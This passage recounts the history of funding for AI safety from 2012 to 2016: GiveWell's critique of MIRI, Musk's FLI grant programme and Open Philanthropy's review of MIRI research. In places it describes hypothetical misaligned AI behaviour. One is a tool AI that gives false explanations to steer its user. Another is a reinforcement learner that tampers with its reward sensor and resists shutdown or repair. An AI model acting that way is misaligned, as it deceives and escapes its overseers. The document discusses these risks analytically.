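By May 2012 GiveWell had opened a branch that could consider charities in any field, so Karnofsky could no longer tell people that the Institute was outside its scope. He published his verdict on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see it, after Amodei, Beckstead, Cari Tuna and others had commented on a draft. He still thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, but he advised donors not to give to the Institute.

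Karnofsky began with the Institute's plan to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would let programmers give an extremely powerful AI goals compatible with human values. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal proof that the AI was safe, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the Institute switched it on. The proof might rest on the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have an inaccurate model of the world. Cryptographers still made such mistakes after decades of proving systems secure, but they could learn from each failure, whereas the Institute proposed to risk the world on an untested theory.

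His second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An "agent", by contrast, works out the best action and then carries it out. If programmers could separate the calculation from the action, they could build a very capable AI that only reported its conclusions. People could then use it to study the safety problem, and might no longer need any of the Institute's earlier theory.

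Karnofsky anticipated the objection that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power. He argued that a team willing to take that risk would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Institute's theory, so the world would need security measures against such teams instead.

Third, he thought the Institute's scenario required too many things to happen in a particular way. Specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same task, as seemed to be the case with existing software. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that most likely the Institute's work would have no effect, and any effect it did have would increase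 the danger.

Yudkowsky (2012) answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a tool would need the same safety experts as an agent. To give useful advice, it would have to model the user and the world, choose among possible plans without examining all of them, and explain its choice. Programmers would have to define a good explanation mathematically. A system rewarded for good results might give a false explanation that led the user to follow the plan it had scored highest. Rewarding accurate beliefs would cause other failures. Users often could not check the advice. For example, if a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

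He also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds, because waiting for a human is too slow or too expensive. He said the Institute had not neglected an obvious idea, since leading AI researchers and science fiction writers had proposed many solutions to the problem, and tool AI was not usually the first they thought of.

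Tallinn had raised a related problem in 2011. Even if the AI only answered questions, somebody could write a simple program that kept asking it what to do next and carried out each answer. Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent.

These replies seriously weakened the idea that tools would make safety research unnecessary, but gave less support to the claim that the Institute's own research would help. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that reckless competitors were dangerous. A donor who accepted this could as easily have funded work on security or regulation as on Friendliness theory.

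### What the Institute conceded

Karnofsky also doubted that the Institute could do the work well, even if its theory was right. Muehlhauser had read a draft of the criticism and generally agreed with the complaints, especially those about past competence. Where he thought Karnofsky was wrong, he admitted that the Institute had not clearly explained why. That summer he answered each complaint in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

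| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| The Institute had written a great deal but had no clear response to his main objections | Partly conceded. Its arguments were often vague, and better ones would take time and money to write |
| It had few impressive endorsements, and both Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to disagree with its views | Mostly conceded. The Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
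| It avoided tests of its ability, such as making products | Partly conceded. Tests were important, but products would distract it from its mission |
| Its staff believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational | Partly conceded. He and his colleagues had often overestimated themselves, though he still thought them more rational than most people |
| It spent most of its time on blogging and rationality training, not AI theory | Rejected. It first had to find suitable mathematicians and a few million dollars a year to pay for a research team |
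| The 2009 theft had cost it 22% of that year's budget | Conceded that the concern was fair |

Comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* say that the Institute's board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft, but reported it anyway, partly to stop the embezzler from moving on to other charities. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and kept it secret. Donors who compare charities by their published losses will therefore penalise the honest ones. But Karnofsky had also asked for a proper public account of what had happened, and the Institute could have given one without further harming its reputation for honesty.

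Neither man relied on Pascal's mugging, the argument that even a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can justify a donation. Muehlhauser thought the Institute had a substantial chance of making a difference. They disagreed more deeply about which charities to compare it with. Muehlhauser was writing for people who already thought existential risk was the most important problem and only had to choose between the few groups working on it. Karnofsky compared the Institute with every organisation that asked for donations. He also held broad missions to a higher standard, because a group that promises to reduce AI risk by building a community gives donors much less to check than one that promises to prove a particular theorem.

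Karnofsky recommended that donors who cared only about existential risk use a donor-advised fund, a charity account that lets them give money irrevocably now and advise later on which groups should receive it. Waiting would give the Institute a reason to improve and leave money for any better group that came along. Muehlhauser replied that the charity holding the account need not follow the donor's advice, and that reforming the Institute would be easier than building a replacement. The case for waiting depended heavily on how likely a replacement was to appear within five or ten years, a question one reader raised but nobody in 2012 could answer confidently.

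Readers were divided. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one reader who had often heard on LessWrong that people should give to the Institute said Karnofsky's criticism had persuaded them. Another thought he had only summarised what many members already believed. A sceptic reduced the Institute's response to an admission that it was bad and a promise to get better.

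### The reforms

Many of the changes had started before the post appeared. The Institute began compiling monthly financial reports in December 2010, two months before Karnofsky's interview. In August 2011 it published its first strategic plan as part of an effort to be more transparent (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2011). Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent over a hundred hours on the plan as an intern. The Institute also set up a donor database and began issuing monthly progress reports. Karnofsky welcomed the strategic plan but found few measurable goals in it beyond simple ones such as a new website.

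Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about why such basic steps had taken eleven years. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements required more money than the Institute had previously received. Muehlhauser replied that most of them cost very little and came from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he took over, he had phoned the Institute's advisers, and most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky later said that he had not meant to blame everything on money, and that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation himself.

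This argument mattered to donors because, if the Institute needed money before it could improve, withholding gifts would keep it weak. Muehlhauser's account suggests that most of the reforms needed a competent manager more than a bigger budget. A full audit was an exception. In the summer of 2012 the Institute was still hiring a bookkeeper to put its accounts in order, and it offered to reserve gifts for an audit if donors asked. One reader's friend, an accounting student, had said he would never give to an unaudited charity.

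Muehlhauser also moved the Institute towards research. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that it is hard to give an AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control, because human values are too complex to specify easily. The paper appeared in an academic collection, so it partly met Karnofsky's request for publications. But it drew on philosophy and psychology, and he had told the staff in 2011 that philosophy papers were of questionable relevance. A workshop in November 2012 produced more technical work on how a mathematical system could use probabilities to reason about its own reliability.

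The Singularity Institute handed its rationality training to a new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Institute had still called itself a networking centre and boasted of a Summit that drew about 1,000 people. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education business, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion with the university. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

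The new name also helped the organisation seem respectable, since "machine intelligence research" sounded like something a university might do. One supporter had admitted being embarrassed to say the old name aloud, because many people took the word "singularity" as a sign of craziness.

### Income and credit

The Institute's income grew in these years, but the figures show only roughly how much. Its gross receipts for 2009, the total a charity reports on its tax return before subtracting costs, were $631,794, and it expected more for 2010. In the summer of 2012 Yudkowsky said that donations had not yet reached $2 million a year, so they were at most about three times the 2009 total. Gross receipts also include ticket sales, so selling the Summit would have lowered them even if donations had stayed the same.

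These totals cannot show whether the criticism helped or hurt fundraising. Yudkowsky's remark about extra money implies that income had already risen by May 2012. The Institute also had other ways of attracting donors, such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, the sort of activity Karnofsky had thought remote from its goals.

Karnofsky's influence on the reforms is easier to trace, though he was not the only person asking for them. When a donor cited the 2011 interview against the Institute that December, the Institute pointed to its strategic plan and Muehlhauser's video in reply. The theft had prompted some monitoring of funds before Karnofsky became involved. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser wrote that existing supporters were anxious for the Institute to shift from building a movement to research, and that he had been fighting for this since he took over. The 2012 post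 probably added pressure and gave him a public list of faults to correct, but some of the changes came before it.

GiveWell still did not recommend the Institute, and several years passed before Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk and began to direct large grants to it. In the meantime, he kept talking to the staff. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October in which he pressed them on who was doing what. Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and said that Muehlhauser and two colleagues were running the workshops and the administration. Muehlhauser added that they were also trying out grant applications.

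## 2014–2015: scientists' endorsement and Elon Musk's grant programme

In 2011 Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute for endorsements from people who understood AI, and its staff named Thiel and Tallinn. By January 2015 dozens of experts had publicly endorsed work on AI safety, including both authors of the standard AI textbook, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the main professional association for AI researchers. Their endorsements were for the field in general and did not vouch for MIRI, as the Institute was now called.

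### "Superintelligence" and the public warnings

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could do enormous harm without malice, by pursuing a badly specified goal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* repeats one of his examples, in which a machine told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains because that is the most efficient method. Yudkowsky had been making a similar case for over a decade, mostly online. *Superintelligence* put an Oxford professor and an academic publisher behind the argument, so donors who read it did not have to rely on their trust in Yudkowsky.

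The Centre for Effective Altruism dates the field's rapid growth from the book's publication. The timing fits, but several famous people also issued warnings over the next six months, so we can't tell from the timing how much money the book brought in. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates expressed concern in January, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

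Unlike these men, Stuart Russell did AI research. He was a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook. That November he warned about AI's dangers in a reply to "The Myth of AI", an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. Hawking's warning could reach far more people, but Russell's was better evidence for a donor, since he knew how the systems worked and had little to gain by calling his own field dangerous.

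### New institutes in Cambridge and Boston

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge University in July 2013. Its founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn, who was already one of MIRI's main donors and could afford to support the new centre too. Hawking and Musk became advisers.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston in the spring of 2014, with others including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Tegmark said they had avoided calling it the Existential Risk Institute because "we want to emphasize the positive", The Christian Science Monitor reported.

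The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cost very little to run. Volunteers did most of the work, and it spent nothing on fundraising in 2015. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) says that Tallinn alone paid for FLI's first major conference, and credits Matt Wage, Nisan Stiennon, the writer Sam Harris and Jacob Trefethen with helping to make its other early work possible. At first, the new institutes depended heavily on an existing donor to the field. They gave him more respectable places to donate, and they could approach scientists who would have hesitated to answer an invitation from MIRI.

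### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from CSER. The eleven-member scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, as well as Google's research director Peter Norvig, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Francesca Rossi, president of an international association of AI researchers. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's Oxford institute was on the committee, but several of their staff were among the 79 participants.

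Researchers with no interest in superintelligence could have found plenty to discuss at the conference. It began with overview talks, followed by a session on jobs and economic growth. The next day participants discussed how and when people might create human-level AI, then attended a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. The last session dealt with law and ethics. The organisers joked that if self-driving cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of thank-you notes.

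The organisers kept the press out "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They also promised not to share anyone's talks or remarks without permission. This protected researchers from having tentative remarks about extinction sensationalised in newspapers. Later coverage suggests that the worry was reasonable. The *Monitor* put "robot uprising" in its headline, and *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* appeared on the website of the Oxford Martin School, to which Bostrom's institute belonged. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from learning how far the participants had agreed or what the doubters had said.

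At least one potential funder attended the discussions. Howie Lempel of GiveWell was investigating global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker then growing out of GiveWell.

### An open letter that researchers could sign

FLI published an open letter within a week of the conference. It called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, and said researchers could start on concrete problems immediately. It did not mention extinction or call for a slowdown. A longer document set out possible research in economics, law, computer security and several branches of AI.

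The letter was broad enough that both Yudkowsky and an engineer who wanted self-driving cars to cope with snow could sign it. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, the DeepMind founders, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Research leaders from Facebook and IBM also signed.

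Later that year the association's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed it. By the end of the year more than 8,600 had. Donors cared more about the early signatures than the thousands that followed, because the early signatories included people who ran laboratories, reviewed papers and trained students.

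Because the wording was broad, researchers could sign without fearing human extinction or thinking MIRI's mathematics would help prevent it. A signature showed only that a researcher considered AI safety a legitimate subject, but this was new and valuable.

### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that this agreement had moved Musk to give. Musk had called AI the biggest existential threat three months earlier, so the letter can't have convinced him of the danger, but it may have convinced him that good researchers would take the money.

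FLI set aside $6 million for the first round and invited proposals for research projects or for new centres on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for $105 million in all. FLI used 16 reviewers and narrowed down the applications in two stages.

Some of the rules put applicants off. FLI capped payments for university overheads, such as buildings and administration, at 15% of research costs. On the advice of its first-round reviewers, it also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were unsure whether applying was still worth the effort. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly due to the pressure on budgets, which it thought also helped explain why the winners included little work on deep learning,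 which trains large neural networks on data. This was a serious gap because today's leading AI systems use deep learning, though few people could have known in 2015 that it would matter so much.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011 and now advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Amodei also joined the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. FLI advanced ten of them, and four eventually won grants.

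Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It had found working with FLI awkward, because FLI was both asking for its money and advising it on the quality of the proposals. FLI had polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found far fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They still liked the proposals overall, and decided the final sum after attending the panel's meeting in late June.

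Their money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which FLI could spend only at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project could use only the first year's money, so funding many short projects would have left part of the gift unspent while good applicants went without. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for the short projects, and Lempel helped rework about ten budgets to fit the three-year schedule.

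About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving the other winners less, so Open Philanthropy's contribution probably added fewer than eight.

### Who received the grants

FLI announced the winners on 1 July 2015. The awards listed in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, but the report gives the total as $7.1 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave it as $6.5 million. The table groups the awards by recipient.

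| Recipients | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists and related researchers at universities and a Swiss AI laboratory | 23 | $3.79 million | 56% |
| Bostrom's new centre, shared by Oxford and Cambridge | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Other existing safety and effective altruism groups | 6 | $0.72 million | 11% |
| University projects and meetings on law, weapons, ethics and the economy | 5 | $0.58 million | 9% |
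| Two researchers at Theiss Research, a nonprofit | 2 | $0.12 million | 2% |

Existing safety groups therefore received about a third of the money, most of it through Bostrom's centre. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the centre's grant went to Bostrom's institute and CSER. MIRI's two awards came to $299,310, less than 5% of the total. Russell received more, $342,727, for work on teaching machines human values.

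One of MIRI's awards was for AI Impacts, a small project studying when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the $49,310 award and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

The categories are not clear-cut. For example, the 23 computing awards include $50,000 for Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who had helped launch AI Impacts. At least 14 of the 37 lead researchers had been on the Puerto Rico conference's guest list or in its group photograph, and their awards made up 53% of the money. Even without the award to Bostrom's centre, their share was 40%.

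The organisers had invited people who already cared about the subject, so many of them would have applied anyway. AI safety was a small field, and its funders, advisers and grant recipients overlapped. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, had been a research fellow at Bostrom's institute that January and later joined Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy judged that the panel had chosen on quality, without unduly favouring either the safety groups or mainstream academics. Its staff had seen the proposals and the discussion, but they were not really outside observers because Open Philanthropy had an adviser on the panel.

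### What the grants produced

By April 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) published its review, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended. These figures don't show whether the work made anyone safer or how much of it was new. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that academics were simply relabelling their existing research as safety work. Many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost, so professors had little reason to redirect their laboratories.

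Dewey thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. He had not studied them closely and had little confidence in these opinions. Open Philanthropy also thought that eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway.

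The endorsements may have achieved more than some of the grants. An official at the National Science Foundation, which distributes US government research money, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed the foundation to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. American computer scientists already relied on the foundation for grants, so its call could reach people who would not have applied to a new charity in Boston.

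### The sceptics and their critics

Many scientists remained unconvinced. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, replied to Lanier's essay, and some critics claimed that hardly any real AI researchers shared the concern. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander answered these critics with a list of prominent researchers who did. His list refuted the claim that experts had no such worries, but it could not show what most experts thought.

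Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed AI researchers and published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He used them to challenge the survey of expert opinion that Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in November that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. They argued that the danger came from switching on something more intelligent than the people who had specified its objectives, because its behaviour would be unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960, and nobody had solved it.

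They were right that a dangerous machine would not be safe just because it was forecast to arrive late, but the date still mattered to donors. If superintelligence was a century away, a donor could reasonably wait, much as Karnofsky had suggested in 2012. Supporters of giving immediately needed a reason to think the research would take decades, or that the machines might arrive sooner than most experts expected.

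### Donors, recipients and the press, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 the field still relied on Tallinn, Thiel and MIRI's small donors. Thiel appears to have made his last gift in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. By 2016 Musk and Open Philanthropy had joined the funders, and AI companies were employing a few safety researchers. Cambridge had also opened a second centre, supported by and named after the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects. The Trust's support was better evidence of the field's respectability than another gift from a technology millionaire.

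The money also went to many groups besides MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Many of the organisations with safety programmes in 2016 were university teams with one small FLI grant that would run out within three years unless someone renewed it. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018.

MIRI also grew, and its budget reached $1.75 million in 2016, but Musk's programme explains little of that growth. MIRI and company researchers had already accounted for most of the field's growth in 2015, and the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing that year.

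Press coverage increased before its tone became more measured. FLI counted over 1,000 articles about itself or its members in 2015. In July, Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said the research was meant to keep AI from following the example of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Fortune (2015) was more careful, saying that the feared disasters were not the usual Hollywood kind. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had the impression that popular articles had become somewhat more accurate and sympathetic, but it did not know how large the change was or whether the grants had caused it.

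Most rich donors to AI were still funding its development rather than work on its safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted large gifts announced since 2015, and Musk's $10 million made up less than 2% of the total. The largest, $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, went to MIT for a new college of computing.

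## 2015–2021: Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute. Four years later, the grantmaker he ran, Open Philanthropy, recommended $500,000 for the same organisation, by then called MIRI, and in 2020 it agreed to provide roughly 60% of MIRI's budget for two years. Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on how to spend its money. It employed staff to investigate grants and published many of their reasons, so outsiders can see which of Karnofsky's objections remained.

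### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose which problems to work on before choosing which charities to fund. It judged a problem by its importance (how much is at stake), its neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and its tractability (how much additional money and effort would help). Money does little good when spent on an enormous problem that nobody can do anything about, or on a solvable one that other funders already cover.

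Open Philanthropy's staff first looked at AI in a brief 2015 study, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a 2016 post with nearly the same title, Karnofsky argued for making AI risk a major priority.

Karnofsky's argument that AI risk was important rested on "transformative AI", which he had defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. A dictator or terrorist might misuse such a system, or it might cause a global disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think a disaster caused by a badly specified goal was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But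 he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh a 90% chance that none of this would matter within 20 years.

A rough calculation shows how the criteria depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI, a 5% chance that it then kills everyone, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a $100 million programme would prevent this. The programme then has a 1-in-200,000 chance of saving about 7.4 billion people, or an expected 37,000 lives at roughly $2,700 each. Charity evaluators quote similar figures for malaria nets. Only the 10% figure comes from Karnofsky, and nobody knows how to estimate the programme's chance of success. If that chance were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, each life would cost $270,000.

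Neglectedness was easier to check. The 2015 study found that MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute had budgets of about $1 million each, and that the only big gift was Musk's $10 million. Karnofsky worried for a while that the field had become too crowded to need him, given Musk's money and the attention around it. By 2016 Musk was putting his time and much of his money into a new laboratory, OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale who focused on the risks.

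Tractability had always been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He had put a lot of weight on the argument that any research done then would be useless by the time powerful AI arrived, because the technology would have changed. He said he moved away from this argument because transformative AI might come within 20 years, when existing methods might still be in use, and because he had learned of technical problems that seemed worth studying regardless of when it came.

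One of these problems concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays Atari games gets its reward from the score and can only raise it by playing well. A more capable system acting in the world might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, then try to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. It could pass every earlier test because it had not yet learned enough to find this trick. Researchers could immediately start looking for a design without this flaw.

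One of Open Philanthropy's arguments was weaker. In 2015, its staff did not know whether the scientists who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter believed that people might lose control of AI. The staff argued that donors should take the danger more seriously if the signatories did believe this. If not, the scientists had signed without engaging with the question, which the staff also saw as a reason to prepare. The second half of this argument supports the claim that the problem was neglected, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

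In early 2016 Karnofsky's team looked for critics by asking for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its usual circle. It got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the subject. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

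He also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity could encourage exaggerated press stories, which could lead governments to regulate AI too early and turn researchers against the subject. He saw few grants that were ready to make, so Open Philanthropy's main commitment for 2016 was its senior staff's time.

### Karnofsky's account of his change of mind

On 6 September 2016 Karnofsky published *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the full account. The table compares his earlier objections with his views by 2016.

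| Earlier objection | Karnofsky's view in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Few experts endorsed MIRI's arguments, so they probably had good answers to them | Most had never examined the arguments, and no academic field had all the relevant expertise |
| Programmers could build "tools" that only give advice, and would understand how they worked | Agents might be easier to build than tools, and deep learning made systems very hard to understand |
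| MIRI lacked focus and overrated its own abilities | MIRI had improved its operations, particularly its focus |
| Supporters relied on tiny chances of enormous benefits | MIRI itself had always opposed that argument, and transformative AI might come much sooner than he had thought |
| Research done now would be obsolete when it mattered | Some of it was worth doing whatever the date |

The experts' silence about AI risk mattered most to Karnofsky. In 2012 he assumed that any topic this important would have a community of qualified people, and that if they ignored MIRI, they must have strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. He guessed that one of these was the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risk and were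 either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

The reception of *Superintelligence* gave Karnofsky a clearer test. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully put, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and the critics who replied did not persuade Karnofsky. None of them used Karnofsky's own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him, although he recognised that the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. By then he had known MIRI's version of the argument for about seven years.

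Karnofsky had predicted that critics who were silent about AI risk had strong counterarguments. When they finally spoke, he found none of their counterarguments strong, so he was right to change his mind. This removed a reason for ignoring the danger but did not show how large it was. To judge that, he relied on his technical advisers and on effective altruists, whose arguments he had come to take more seriously.

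### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

Karnofsky accepted that AI was dangerous, but this did not commit him to supporting MIRI. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging in 2010 and now worked for Open Philanthropy, led an investigation into the quality of MIRI's research.

MIRI submitted five recent results, including one it had not yet written up. All five belonged to its "Agent Foundations" programme, which aimed to describe mathematically how a very reliable reasoner would work. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because more money would mean hiring more people like them. This also avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped to write.

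Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, all technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, divided the four papers so that two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

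The strongest paper was about software that checks its own replacements. Such a program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. But a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that a consistent logical system of the kind the program would use cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust proofs from a successor that reasons the same way. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a system that could reason about a chain of programs of any chosen length, each checking the next, by assuming that ever larger mathematical sets exist.

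Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how a reader could admire this work and still not want to fund it. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work he knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". He expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proving theorems, so the problem would probably never come up. The other thought it about as promising as most proposals in the field.

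Reviewers were less enthusiastic about the remaining papers, most of which dealt with assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. For example, if you haven't calculated a distant digit of pi, you should presumably think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3. One outside reader was "not extremely impressed" by a paper on this subject. Another thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had no feel for computer science. This reader liked the general area, though, and admitted to only skimming the other MIRI papers.

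In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director replied to the reviews one by one (Soares, 2016). He agreed that neither of two related papers was compelling on its own. One gave a method whose probabilities followed logical constraints, so that those of claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learned from patterns, such as the digits of pi. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to the unpublished result, which MIRI called "logical induction". He thought the advisers differed from MIRI mainly over how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

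Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared its papers to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also concluded, with much less confidence, that MIRI's programme had less potential than other research Open Philanthropy might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

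MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. It may have been right, but a donor cannot judge progress from a review that would be negative either way. MIRI had no better test to offer, and Open Philanthropy could not think of one beyond the long conversations it was already having.

### Why $500,000

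Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of the reviews. It still chose to give $500,000 rather than nothing. Its staff thought they might have misjudged the research, since few people were qualified to assess it and the most optimistic adviser, Christiano, had thought about the subject the longest. The reviewers also had not assessed MIRI's new work on machine learning. Funding MIRI would probably add researchers to the field without taking them away from the leading laboratories.

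Some of the reasons for the grant had little to do with future research. The advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved something for having written about the problem of AI goals as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also saw a drawback in MIRI's undiplomatic style, which it thought had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety and more afraid of being associated with it.

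The staff thought they could justify any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount they felt would best signal their attitude, which was close to what they expected to give good academics in the field. Karnofsky had asked for achievements and endorsements in 2011, and five years later MIRI still had not satisfied him on its research. It got the money largely because he now thought the problem was so important, and had so few people working on it, that a group he had doubts about was worth keeping going.

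### Why the sums rose
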